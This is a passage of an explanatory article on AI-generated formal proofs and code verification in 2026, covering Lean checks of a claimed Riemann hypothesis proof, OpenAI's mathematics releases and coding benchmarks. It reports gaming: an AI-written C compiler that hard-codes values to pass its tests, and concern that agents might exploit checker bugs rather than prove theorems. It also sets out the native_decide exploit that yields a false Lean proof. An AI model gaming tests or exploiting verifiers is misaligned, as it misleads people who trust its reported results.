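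The condition that s is not 1 shows how small the pitfalls can be. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean has a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction gives about −0.977. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that Loeffler's first version of the statement lacked the condition, and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The statement would have been false if the arbitrary value had been 0, but since it isn't, the condition makes no difference.

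The three statements about Dirichlet L-functions were the release's own, so they had received less scrutiny, but all the statements together are only about twenty lines long. Other theorems need far more reading. Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

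There is also some indirect evidence that the Riemann statement is right. Volunteers combined the proof with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, a bound on the sum of a number's divisors that is equivalent to the hypothesis. They probably couldn't have derived it if the statement had accidentally been too easy.

Answering the second question mostly takes a large computer. On the day of the announcement, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors at MIT. His copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. Dozens of other people also compiled the code and got the same exported proof, a plain record of every step. Later checks used this export, so malicious instructions hidden in the source code could not have affected them.

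The third question covers cheating that compiling doesn't reveal. An author could define an easier statement, call it `RiemannHypothesis` and prove that. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statements without proofs and imports only Mathlib. A program called Comparator then checked that the theorem in Alpöge's code exactly matched the one in their file, including the definitions it relies on. The independently written comparison mode of the proof checker con-leche gave the same result.

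For the fourth question, the volunteers ran the proof through several kernels:

| Kernel | Description | Original proof | 76,000-line version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own | The standard kernel | Accepted every file | Accepted |
| nanoda | Written separately, in the language Rust | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads | Accepted |
| lean4lean | Part of a project to verify a checker and its theory | Accepted every file | Accepted |
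| con-leche | Comes with a proof of its own soundness | Accepted in about 3 minutes on 64 threads | Accepted |
| con-ron | Comes with a proof of its own soundness | Accepted | Accepted |

Extra kernels became more important in 2026, when AI models got good at finding bugs and people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that some users also worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. He has not seen an agent do this unless someone told it to.

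Separately written kernels are unlikely to share a programming mistake, but they all implement the same logic, so an inconsistency in that logic could lead all of them to accept a false result. Breitner built con-leche partly for this reason. It comes with a formal proof, assuming ordinary set theory, that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. The copy supplied with Lean could not check Alpöge's proof because it didn't support one type of definition used there. A newer version supports that type and accepted the proof.

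### A flaw outside the kernel

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. It exploits a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains how:

1. The proof asks for one byte at an astronomically distant position in a short string.
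2. By the function's logical definition, there is nothing there, so the result is the empty string.
3. The compiled version of the same function, which the computer runs for speed, returns the whole original string.
4. Together, the two results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The kernel works from logical definitions and would not have reached the third step by itself. The proof reaches that step with a command called `native_decide`, which runs a compiled program and accepts its answer without proof. Lean then records that answer as an axiom, an assumption that the kernel doesn't check. So the flaw was in the compiled code, and the kernel correctly derived what followed from a false assumption.

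Anyone can expose the trick by typing `#print axioms` and the theorem's name, which lists every assumption the proof depends on. An ordinary Lean proof depends on at most three, called `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The fake proof uses a fourth, with `native_decide` in its name.

Alpöge's code was for Lean 4.33.1, which has the flaw. But Sutherland and Rubinstein each listed the axioms behind the five theorems and found only the standard three, so the proof can't have used the flaw. Listing axioms would not expose a bug in the kernel, because a faulty kernel could accept a bad step without recording a new axiom, and only checking the proof with another kernel is likely to catch such an error.

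### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Anthropic had already used Claude to produce a genuine Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so Claude had to translate and complete a known argument. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents, following a 1995 exposition, wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them.

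The first attempt failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating. Anthropic then added Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements so that agents can see what to prove next. It also stores a plain-language description of each statement, which helps agents find and reuse one another's work. With this platform and a harness built on Claude Code, the same models finished the proof. This is strong evidence that the software around the models matters, although it only organised the work and supplied no mathematics. The earlier runs contributed about 7 percent of the final proof's non-boilerplate lines.

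Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code on a borrowed machine with 96 cores. To check for cheating, he had an agent flag everything that was neither a definition nor a proof. This left about 100 lines, and he found nothing suspicious in them. He thinks the result adds nothing to mathematics, because he was already 99.9 percent sure that Wiles was right, but the speed impressed him.

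That speed is also a clue to when the Lean work on the Riemann project began. The Fermat agents wrote about 1.2 million lines a day. If Claude had started the Riemann code only after the last entry in Alpöge's timeline, on 16 November, it would have needed to write more than 4 million lines a day to finish by the 20th. Anthropic may have used more computing power, but it seems more likely that some of the Lean work overlapped with the search.

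### A human draft on the same day

Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, also posted a draft proof of the generalised hypothesis on 20 November, a 940-page work that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, and Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of different AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Masullo describes the draft as far from ready, according to Mowshowitz.

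Within about a day, volunteers used Lean to certify 17 million lines that nobody had read, while a far shorter human proof was still uncertain after months of expert reading. The models that helped readers with Masullo's draft also checked for errors, but their results have to be used differently from Lean's. When a model flags a gap, a mathematician can look at the passage and decide whether the gap is real. If the models had found nothing, an expert would still have had to read all 940 pages.

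## OpenAI's proofs, with and without a Lean check

Alpöge published the Riemann proof as Lean code with almost no prose. OpenAI released most of its 2026 mathematics as papers in ordinary language, only some with Lean proofs. Its releases therefore give some idea of how often a model's written proofs are right before any formal check, and what the check adds.

### Proofs that only people checked

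On 5 February, eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, made up of ten lemmas, or minor theorems, from their own research whose proofs they had not published. They also ran their own tests of language models on the lemmas. The models wrote a confident proof of every lemma, but only two were right, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed.

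OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six attempts had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps, and OpenAI lowered the count to "at least five" in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), posted six days later. By then it had withdrawn problem 2, and several others were still under review.

People did much of the checking and sometimes guided the model. OpenAI's staff suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, and they passed its work back and forth with ChatGPT for verification. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts by hand. The model's score of five out of ten therefore includes this help. The withdrawn proof was one of only six that the company had singled out as probably right.

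In May, another unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. Erdős thought the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, but the model showed that some arrangements have far more pairs than that would allow. *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026) reports that it was a general-purpose reasoning model and that outside mathematicians reviewed the proof. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, helped with the review.

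Bloom had reason to be careful. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president had claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found solutions in existing papers that Bloom didn't know about. Lean would not have exposed that mistake, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the result is new.

The best count of errors in written AI proofs comes from First Proof's second round, in June. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses that academic teams had built around public models on ten new problems. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts refereed the 39 resulting proofs much as they would for a journal, without knowing which system wrote each one.

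For seven of the ten problems, at least one of four systems produced a proof that needed no more than minor corrections, with experts picking out the good proofs afterwards. No proof passed on the other three problems, and one of the four systems failed on problem 2, so at least 12 of the 39 proofs were wrong or needed major repairs. The problems were harder than average research lemmas because the organisers had first checked that several strong models couldn't solve them within half an hour.

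The referees repeatedly found that the proofs gave routine steps in great detail but too little for the hardest ones, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. Lean is good at catching such gaps because it checks every step. The referees also found that several solutions to problem 2 copied the phrasing and labels of an earlier paper without citing it, which Lean would not have caught.

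### August: the argument first, Lean afterwards

On 1 August OpenAI released ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. One was the first example of a non-sofic group. A group is a set of symmetries, and it is sofic if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can approximate it. Nobody had known whether every group is sofic. Another result settled how large a convex body can be if its centre of mass is the only point with whole-number coordinates inside it.

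The work went in this order, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*:

1. An internal version of the model Astra found the arguments. The tokens for all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices.
2. People turned the arguments into manuscripts with the help of the same model.
3. The model translated each argument into Lean.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that none of the ten Lean proofs contained "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step. A mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem.

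AlphaProof needed Lean's response to every step, but by OpenAI's account, its model in August already had its arguments when the formalisation began. This order is evidence against the claim that verifiers are what make these systems succeed, at least in the search for proofs.

The ten Lean proofs are weaker evidence that the model is usually right. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve, so the ten may be the only successes from a much longer list. Formalising an argument can also fix errors in it, so a complete Lean proof doesn't show that the model's original written argument was sound.

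The order of work doesn't show how Astra was trained. It may have learned from a checker's verdicts, as DeepSeek-R1 did, but on harder problems. OpenAI's James Lee said in February that a main aim for the model then in training was more rigorous thinking, but he didn't explain how the company rewarded rigour. If OpenAI used Lean for this, a symbolic program deserves part of the credit for all ten results, but if it used neural judges or expert grades, most of the credit for training belongs to those.

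Marcus applauded the August results but doubted that the same success would carry over to cancer research or military strategy, which lack mathematics' right-or-wrong feedback and endless supply of synthetic practice problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, he also passed on Alpöge's claim that Anthropic's public model Claude Fable had reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours, from a generic prompt and without the internet. Alpöge works for Anthropic, and nobody has publicly run the two models under the same conditions. If he is right, the arguments didn't depend on anything unique to OpenAI's system, though Anthropic may well train its models with formal checkers too.

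### October: 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

Less than a day later, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A single sign error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more, some because of gaps in a proof or a misstated theorem, and others only to clarify assumptions or update a citation. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026) gives these details and quotes a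 spokesperson saying that the company welcomes scrutiny, repairs errors where it can and otherwise withdraws the paper.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release in *On mass-produced math* four days after it appeared. They report that 42 percent of the results had a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI claimed a full solution to 63 percent of the 372 problems.

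We can use these figures to partly answer Marcus's question of whether Lean helped to find the proofs in this release. More than half of the results had no complete Lean proof when OpenAI published them, though the company said it would add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. So the model can't have found those results by completing a proof in Lean. It may still have used Lean to check individual steps, or learned from Lean in training.

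The counts from the different tests look like this:

| Date | Proofs | Main check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 10 lemmas, tried by First Proof's organisers | The organisers | 2 lemmas correctly proved |
| February | 10 attempts by OpenAI's internal model | Outside experts and OpenAI's staff | At least 5 probably right |
| June | 39 proofs by four systems | At least two referees each | At least 12 wrong or in need of major repair |
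| August | 10 results from OpenAI | Lean | All 10 theorems proved |
| October | 722 manuscripts from OpenAI | Lean for 42 percent of results | 3 withdrawn and 14 revised by 10 October |

The 80 percent and 2 percent error rates are not directly comparable. The October figure includes only errors found within four days, and few experts can have read many of the manuscripts in that time. The first three rows also cover every problem in the test, while the last two cover only what OpenAI chose to publish.

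That choice matters a great deal. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so more than 3,600 led to nothing worth publishing. Suppose that 360 of the 372 published results are right. Then 12 of the roughly 3,640 failures were published, or about one in 300. The model may have recognised most of its failures and reported that it had no proof, or some other filter may have removed them. Either way, the process was very good at rejecting bad proofs, even without a complete Lean proof for most of the results.

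Errors in such a large release can also spread from one result to another. One of the release's most important results shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three results had an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 86 percent. A Lean proof of the final theorem would remove this worry, because it has to include everything the theorem depends on.

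The release also contained a 199-page proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. This result did have a Lean proof. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so there was little room for mistranslation. The full hypothesis, proved in November, implies the same result.

### Which Navier–Stokes problem

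A month earlier, OpenAI had published its best-known result of the year, a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of a fluid such as water:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an external force. A further equation, ∇ · u = 0, means the fluid can't be compressed. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

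The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves it. Statements A and B assert that a smooth flow with no external force stays smooth forever. Statements C and D assert that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force, the flow doesn't stay smooth. A and C concern all of space, while B and D concern a flow that repeats periodically in space. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force drives a fluid initially at rest into a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit, although its energy stays finite.

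The force must be smooth, because pushing a fluid infinitely hard would easily break it. Quanta Magazine notes that mathematicians had sometimes made fluids behave strangely by using ungainly forces, which the prize problem rules out. The proof leaves open whether a fluid can break down with no force at all, since A and C could both be true.

Unlike the single prompts of October, this search used groups of cooperating agents, which ran on a model stronger than GPT-6 Astra and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents. OpenAI's researchers steered the work by moving agents from other problems and passing useful ideas between groups. The agents had a proof after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean. A weaker model could write the Lean version, which suggests that finding the argument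 was the harder part.

Lean also has a new use in claiming priority. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had worked on related equations with Alpöge, held back one of his results because its Lean check had not finished. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) compares a Lean check to a time-stamp because it lets people claim a theorem before they have written it up properly.

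### A wrong proof that becomes a right one

OpenAI described its Lean code as a formalisation of the results in its paper. It is natural to infer that the paper's proof is correct, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that this doesn't follow. They begin with a school-level example. The claim is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof they supplied was wrong. It factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0 this product is −1, while p(0) is 1, so the factorisation can't be right. The first factor is also negative there.

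They gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a proof that Lean accepted, but it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which neither factor is negative. Someone who saw only the original proof and was told that "the proof is checked in Lean" would have believed a false factorisation.

In a second example, the written proof shows that the trace of the square of a symmetric matrix is never negative, starting with a change to more convenient coordinates. The model's Lean proof skipped that change and reached the result more directly. Both proofs are correct, but Lean did not check the written one.

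The cause is the way such systems usually work. The model starts with a formal statement of the theorem and a written proof. Using the written proof as a guide, it drafts a Lean proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the draft proves the theorem, but nothing checks whether it follows the written argument. If that argument is wrong, Lean will accept a draft only after the model has found a different one. This resembles a training checker that looks only at the final answer, except that every proof Lean accepts is correct.

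### Four derivatives or five

The same thing happened in the Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper concerns a function F on a torus, which one can picture as a square whose opposite edges are joined. The task is to find the function φ whose rate of change in the direction v = (√2 − 1, 1) is F, and to bound the size of φ. Let ‖F‖ₘ be the largest absolute value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m takes. The paper and the Lean code give different bounds:

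Paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean version is weaker because it gives a bound only if one more derivative of F is bounded.

To see where the numbers come from, split F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂).

1. Taking the rate of change in direction v multiplies each wave by a constant times (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. To recover φ from F, one has to divide by this number.
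2. The number is never zero for the waves in question, but it can be small. At k = (12, −5) it is about −0.03. Dividing by it can enlarge a wave by a factor that grows at most in proportion to |k|, the length of k.
3. Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies each wave by up to about |k|ᵐ more.
4. If m + 4 derivatives of F are under control, the waves in F shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. After steps 2 and 3, what remains shrinks like 1/|k|³.
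5. The number of waves with |k| near r grows in proportion to r. Their total contribution is therefore about r × 1/r³ = 1/r², and the sum of 1/r² over all r is finite.

The Lean proof uses m + 5 derivatives, so the waves shrink like 1/|k|⁴ and the sum is finite with more to spare.

By this reasoning, the paper's bound is also right. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof contains an error, and this mismatch is mild. The functions in the proof have derivatives of every order, so the weaker bound was enough to prove the final theorem. But another mathematician might use Lemma 8.6 on a function with only m + 4 derivatives. The lemma as written in the paper allows this, but Lean has not checked that case.

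The second mismatch is more substantial. To show that two solutions of the equations must be the same, a later step in the paper bounds an effect of the pressure near the edge of a large region. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place, and neither bound can simply replace the other. The paper also cites a known theorem about certain integral operators, whereas the Lean proof uses an easier fact about them, perhaps because the theorem would have been laborious to formalise.

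So the theorem is proved, but referees still need to check the paper's proof. Lean makes their task easier, because they know that the theorem is true and that at least one similar argument proves it. They still can't skip it if other people are going to build on the proof's intermediate steps. Within a few months of OpenAI's unit-distance result, for example, mathematicians had written at least five papers that developed it further, including one that disproved another well-known conjecture. A Lean file of millions of lines is much harder to use in this way.

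### Why no translator can be perfect

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate all mathematical text into Lean faithfully. Their example is a textbook with a long list of polynomials. For one polynomial p, the author defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

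The remark is trivial if r exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest n without one, so the remark refers to a number r that doesn't exist. A faithful translator has to detect this and refuse to translate the remark, so for any polynomial on the list it has to decide whether there is an n for which the equation has no solution.

No program can always decide this. A theorem shows that polynomial equations can encode computer programs, so that the equation for n has a solution exactly when a given program stops on input n. The translator's question then becomes whether there is any input on which the program runs forever. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. The translator's question is harder still, because even with a hypothetical device that answered Turing's question for one input at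 a time, the translator might have to check infinitely many inputs before it could say that the program always stops. Bastounis and colleagues also construct definitions that lead to even harder questions, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

Lean's conventions can hide the problem. If the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so the textbook's n, the smallest one without a solution, doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, much as Mathlib's zeta function has a value at 1. So n is 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts the remark as a theorem.

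The result is correct, but it matters less in practice than the paper's phrase "harder than any computational problem" suggests. It rules out a translator that can correctly translate every text anyone could write. Human translators can't meet that standard either, unless human minds can do what no computer can. Mathematicians are also supposed to prove that a number exists before they use it in a paper. A cautious translator could ask for that proof, or state the theorem with the condition "if such an n exists". We would need experiments to find out how often translators make mistakes on ordinary mathematics.

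In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations, but Lean users soon found serious errors in the code. Bastounis and colleagues quote some of their comments. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 percent of the target statements, and he couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent reported that the algebraic geometry folder seemed to prove only what was already in Mathlib. These errors are worse than those in the Navier–Stokes code because they affect the statements of the theorems.

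Meta had used other AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful, and those systems evidently missed a great deal. GPT-6 Astra did better on the Navier–Stokes proof, describing each of the two mismatches after about three minutes. But Bastounis and colleagues had told it which lemma and bound to look at, and they then compared the paper with the code by hand, which they call "delicate and highly time consuming".

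## Program code: from tests to proofs

Mathematicians accept a theorem only when someone has proved it, but programmers usually accept code after running it on some examples. A test checks a program's output for one input, while a proof covers every input that the specification allows, including those nobody thought to try. Coding agents mostly use tests to check their code, but in 2026 they also began to produce proofs about real software.

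### A bug that three tests miss

This Python function is supposed to sort a list of numbers:

```
def sort(xs):
    if xs == []:
        return []
    p = xs[0]
    smaller = [x for x in xs if x < p]
    larger = [x for x in xs if x > p]
    return sort(smaller) + [p] + sort(larger)
```

The program takes the first number, puts the smaller numbers before it and the larger ones after it, and sorts each group in the same way. It passes tests on the lists [], [3, 1, 2] and [5, −4, 9, 0]. But it turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2], because the second 2 is neither smaller nor larger than the first.

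More tests help only if some of them contain a duplicate. If a program generates random lists of five 32-bit numbers, only about one list in 430 million has a repeated number, so a million tests have about a 0.2 percent chance of finding the bug. If the numbers run from 1 to 10 instead, about 70 percent of the lists have a repeat, and a few tests are enough. But someone has to choose that range, and a programmer who thought of duplicates would probably have written the right test anyway.

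The specification needs some care too. "The output is in ascending order" doesn't rule out the bug, or even a function that always returns an empty list. Adding that the same numbers must appear in the input and the output excludes the empty list but still allows the bug, since 2 does appear in both. The output also has to contain each number as many times as the input does. In Lean:

`theorem sort_correct (xs : List Int) : (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs`

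The first half states that no number comes before a smaller one, and the second that the output is a rearrangement of the input.

Anyone who tries to prove this about the faulty function will get stuck at the bug. The natural proof assumes that the function sorts all shorter lists correctly and then deals with the next length. It succeeds in showing that the output is in order. To show that the output is a rearrangement of the input, it needs every number after the first to end up in one of the two groups, but a second copy of p ends up in neither. Building the groups from the rest of the list, `xs[1:]`, and putting numbers equal to p in the second group fixes the bug, and the proof then works for lists of every length.

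ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) goes through the same steps with real code, a Lean program that unpacks files in the Zstandard compression format. One of its functions builds a decoding table from a list of probabilities. The format's official description gives three sample tables, which serve as tests. The programmer then stated four properties that every table must have, for example that no entry can lead to a position outside the table. Several language models could prove all four in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They first had to rewrite part of the function in a style that suits proofs. The finished decompressor is ten times slower than the standard one.

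Proofs of this kind used to take far more work. The engineers who proved the operating-system kernel seL4 correct spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses tests to check an agent's work. In each of its 500 tasks, the agent reads a description of a fault and changes the code to fix it. The benchmark then runs tests hidden from the agent. Some of these tests failed before the original programmers' repair and passed after it, and the others check that nothing else has broken.

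In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had audited the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests were too narrow. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions, so a correct repair under any other name fails.
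- In 26, the tests were too wide. The original programmers had fixed three faults in a function for modular roots at once. The task describes one of them, but the tests check all three.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous problems.

Those 82 problems are 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them honestly, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the previous six months.

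But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't mention, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the project had added it in about that version. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or the task's wording for at least some problems. So a model could work out a correct repair and still fail the tests, while another could pass because it remembered the expected name.

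The audit covered only problems that a model tended to fail, so it can't be used to estimate how often tests accept wrong repairs. Other researchers have also found tests that accept wrong repairs, as described in the evidence on reward hacking.

The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode to reduce both kinds of error. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each task, and defined what they would merge. Grading combines tests with rubrics and other checks. Cognition reports 81 percent fewer false positives than on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI now recommends. If SWE-bench Pro accepted 10 percent of wrong repairs, FrontierCode would accept 1.9 percent. For an agent that is right a fifth of the time, the share of accepted repairs that are right would then rise from 71 to 93 percent.

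According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each submission earns points on a weighted rubric, but failing a single "blocker" criterion or looking up the solution online reduces the score to zero. Version 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, still grades whether a maintainer would merge the change. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on it, the best result in Anthropic's comparison the following month.

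A grader using a rubric can reject a clumsy repair that passes every test. Rubric grading is therefore a better check than running tests, but it is less symbolic because it relies on a judge, presumably a language model for most of the grading.

### What Bun's tests contributed

Tests work best when they already exist and the task is to reproduce what a program does. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, had about 535,000 lines of code in the language Zig. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to rewrite it in Rust. The work took 11 days with one engineer supervising, as Sumner recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*.

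Bun's tests are mostly JavaScript and TypeScript programs, so they can run on both the old and new versions. With a suite like this, agents can see what still fails and people can judge when the port is finished. Running the old program also shows what the new one should do with any particular input. An agent writing new software has neither an existing test suite nor an old program to run.

Nobody has repeated the port without the tests, so their contribution is hard to measure. Bun had a test suite before 2026, so the tests can't be why the port became possible that year; what had changed was the model and its harness. But without the tests, a rewrite of half a million lines in 11 days would have been hard to trust.

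The Rust compiler also checks the new code, and its check is closer to a proof. Outside sections marked `unsafe`, it rejects any code that could use memory after releasing it, whatever the input. Tests find such an error only if one of them triggers it.

Tests are less reassuring when an agent writes a new program mainly to pass them. Anthropic had parallel agents write a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and it can compile a working Linux kernel. But de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, says that the compiler hard-codes some values to satisfy its test suite. Leonardo de Moura is Lean's chief architect and has an interest in formal proof as the alternative, but the risk he describes is the same reward hacking that occurs in training.

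### Proposing an invariant and checking it

Proving something about a loop usually requires an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass, stays true after every pass, and implies the desired result when the loop ends. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program, but checking a proposed one is usually much easier than finding it, as with factoring. A study from June 2026 measured how much symbolic help a language model needs to propose invariants.

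Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, built a system called VeriBMC around ESBMC, an existing program that checks C code with logical solvers. One of their examples is a short loop with two variables. At the start, x is 1 and y can be any number. Each pass sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x, and the loop stops once x is greater than 10. The system has to prove that y is below 10 at the end. It works in three phases:

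1. ESBMC tries the program as it stands. It can't decide this one.
2. A simple routine writes down comparisons between the variables and the constants in the code, at most 60 of them here, and ESBMC keeps those that hold throughout the loop. It keeps x ≥ 1 and x ≥ 0, which don't imply anything about y.
3. A language model sees the code and the facts so far, and proposes that y = 0 and that either x = 1 or x + y = 11. ESBMC rejects this, because y needn't start at 0. The system then splits the proposal and checks each half, and ESBMC accepts the second. When the loop ends, x is at least 11, so y = 11 − x is at most 0, and the proof is complete.

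The study used 499 short programs. ESBMC settled 111 of them in the first phase. Another 323 needed a later phase, and the rule-generated comparisons were enough for 75 of those without any language model. The other 248 needed at least one proposal from a model. (Three more were provable only if integers can grow without limit, and 62 defeated every version of the system.)

Pirzada and colleagues ran five open models with and without the rule-generated candidates:

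| Model | Parameters (billions) | Solved without the candidates | Solved with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 294 | 330 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 319 | 341 | 22 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 | 395 | 410 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 367 | 370 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS | 120 | 414 | 414 | 0 |

The largest model solved as many programs on its own as it did with the 75 easy ones done for it, so it could evidently find those invariants, or equally useful ones, without help. The 8-billion-parameter model could make up for only about half of the 75. This fits the pattern of a tool helping a weak model a lot and a strong one hardly at all.

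The pattern is not perfectly regular, since the 20-billion-parameter model did better than the 32-billion one without help but still gained more. The gains also don't come purely from the candidates, because in the runs without them the system also stopped splitting the models' proposals into parts and reusing the valid ones. The figure of 36 uses the best of three runs with the candidates, and an average run would put the gain at about 30.

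The zero in the last row means that the largest model no longer needed symbolic help with proposing. ESBMC still checked every proposal in all of these runs, so the study didn't test whether the model could do without a symbolic checker.

Using a better model helped more than adding the rules. Without the candidates, the largest model solved 120 more programs than the 8-billion-parameter one, and the candidates narrowed that gap by 36. In another experiment, Pirzada and colleagues had the 120-billion-parameter model correct a weaker model's proposals. This added 47 programs to Llama's total and 64 to the smallest Qwen model's, beyond the gains from the rules.

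The network looks less important when compared with a stronger symbolic baseline, as it did in geometry. If we count the programs that need unlimited integers, the first two phases solve 189 programs without a language model and the best hybrid solves 431, a difference of 242. CPAchecker, an older verification tool with no neural network, solves 282, so the hybrid's lead over it is only 149.

Most of the programs have a single loop and use only whole numbers. They are also public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

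### A compression library with a proof

In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a compression library that a huge range of software uses. Claude had no special training in theorem proving. The result, lean-zip, came about in four steps, according to de Moura:

1. Claude wrote a readable version of the library in Lean.
2. That version passed zlib's existing tests.
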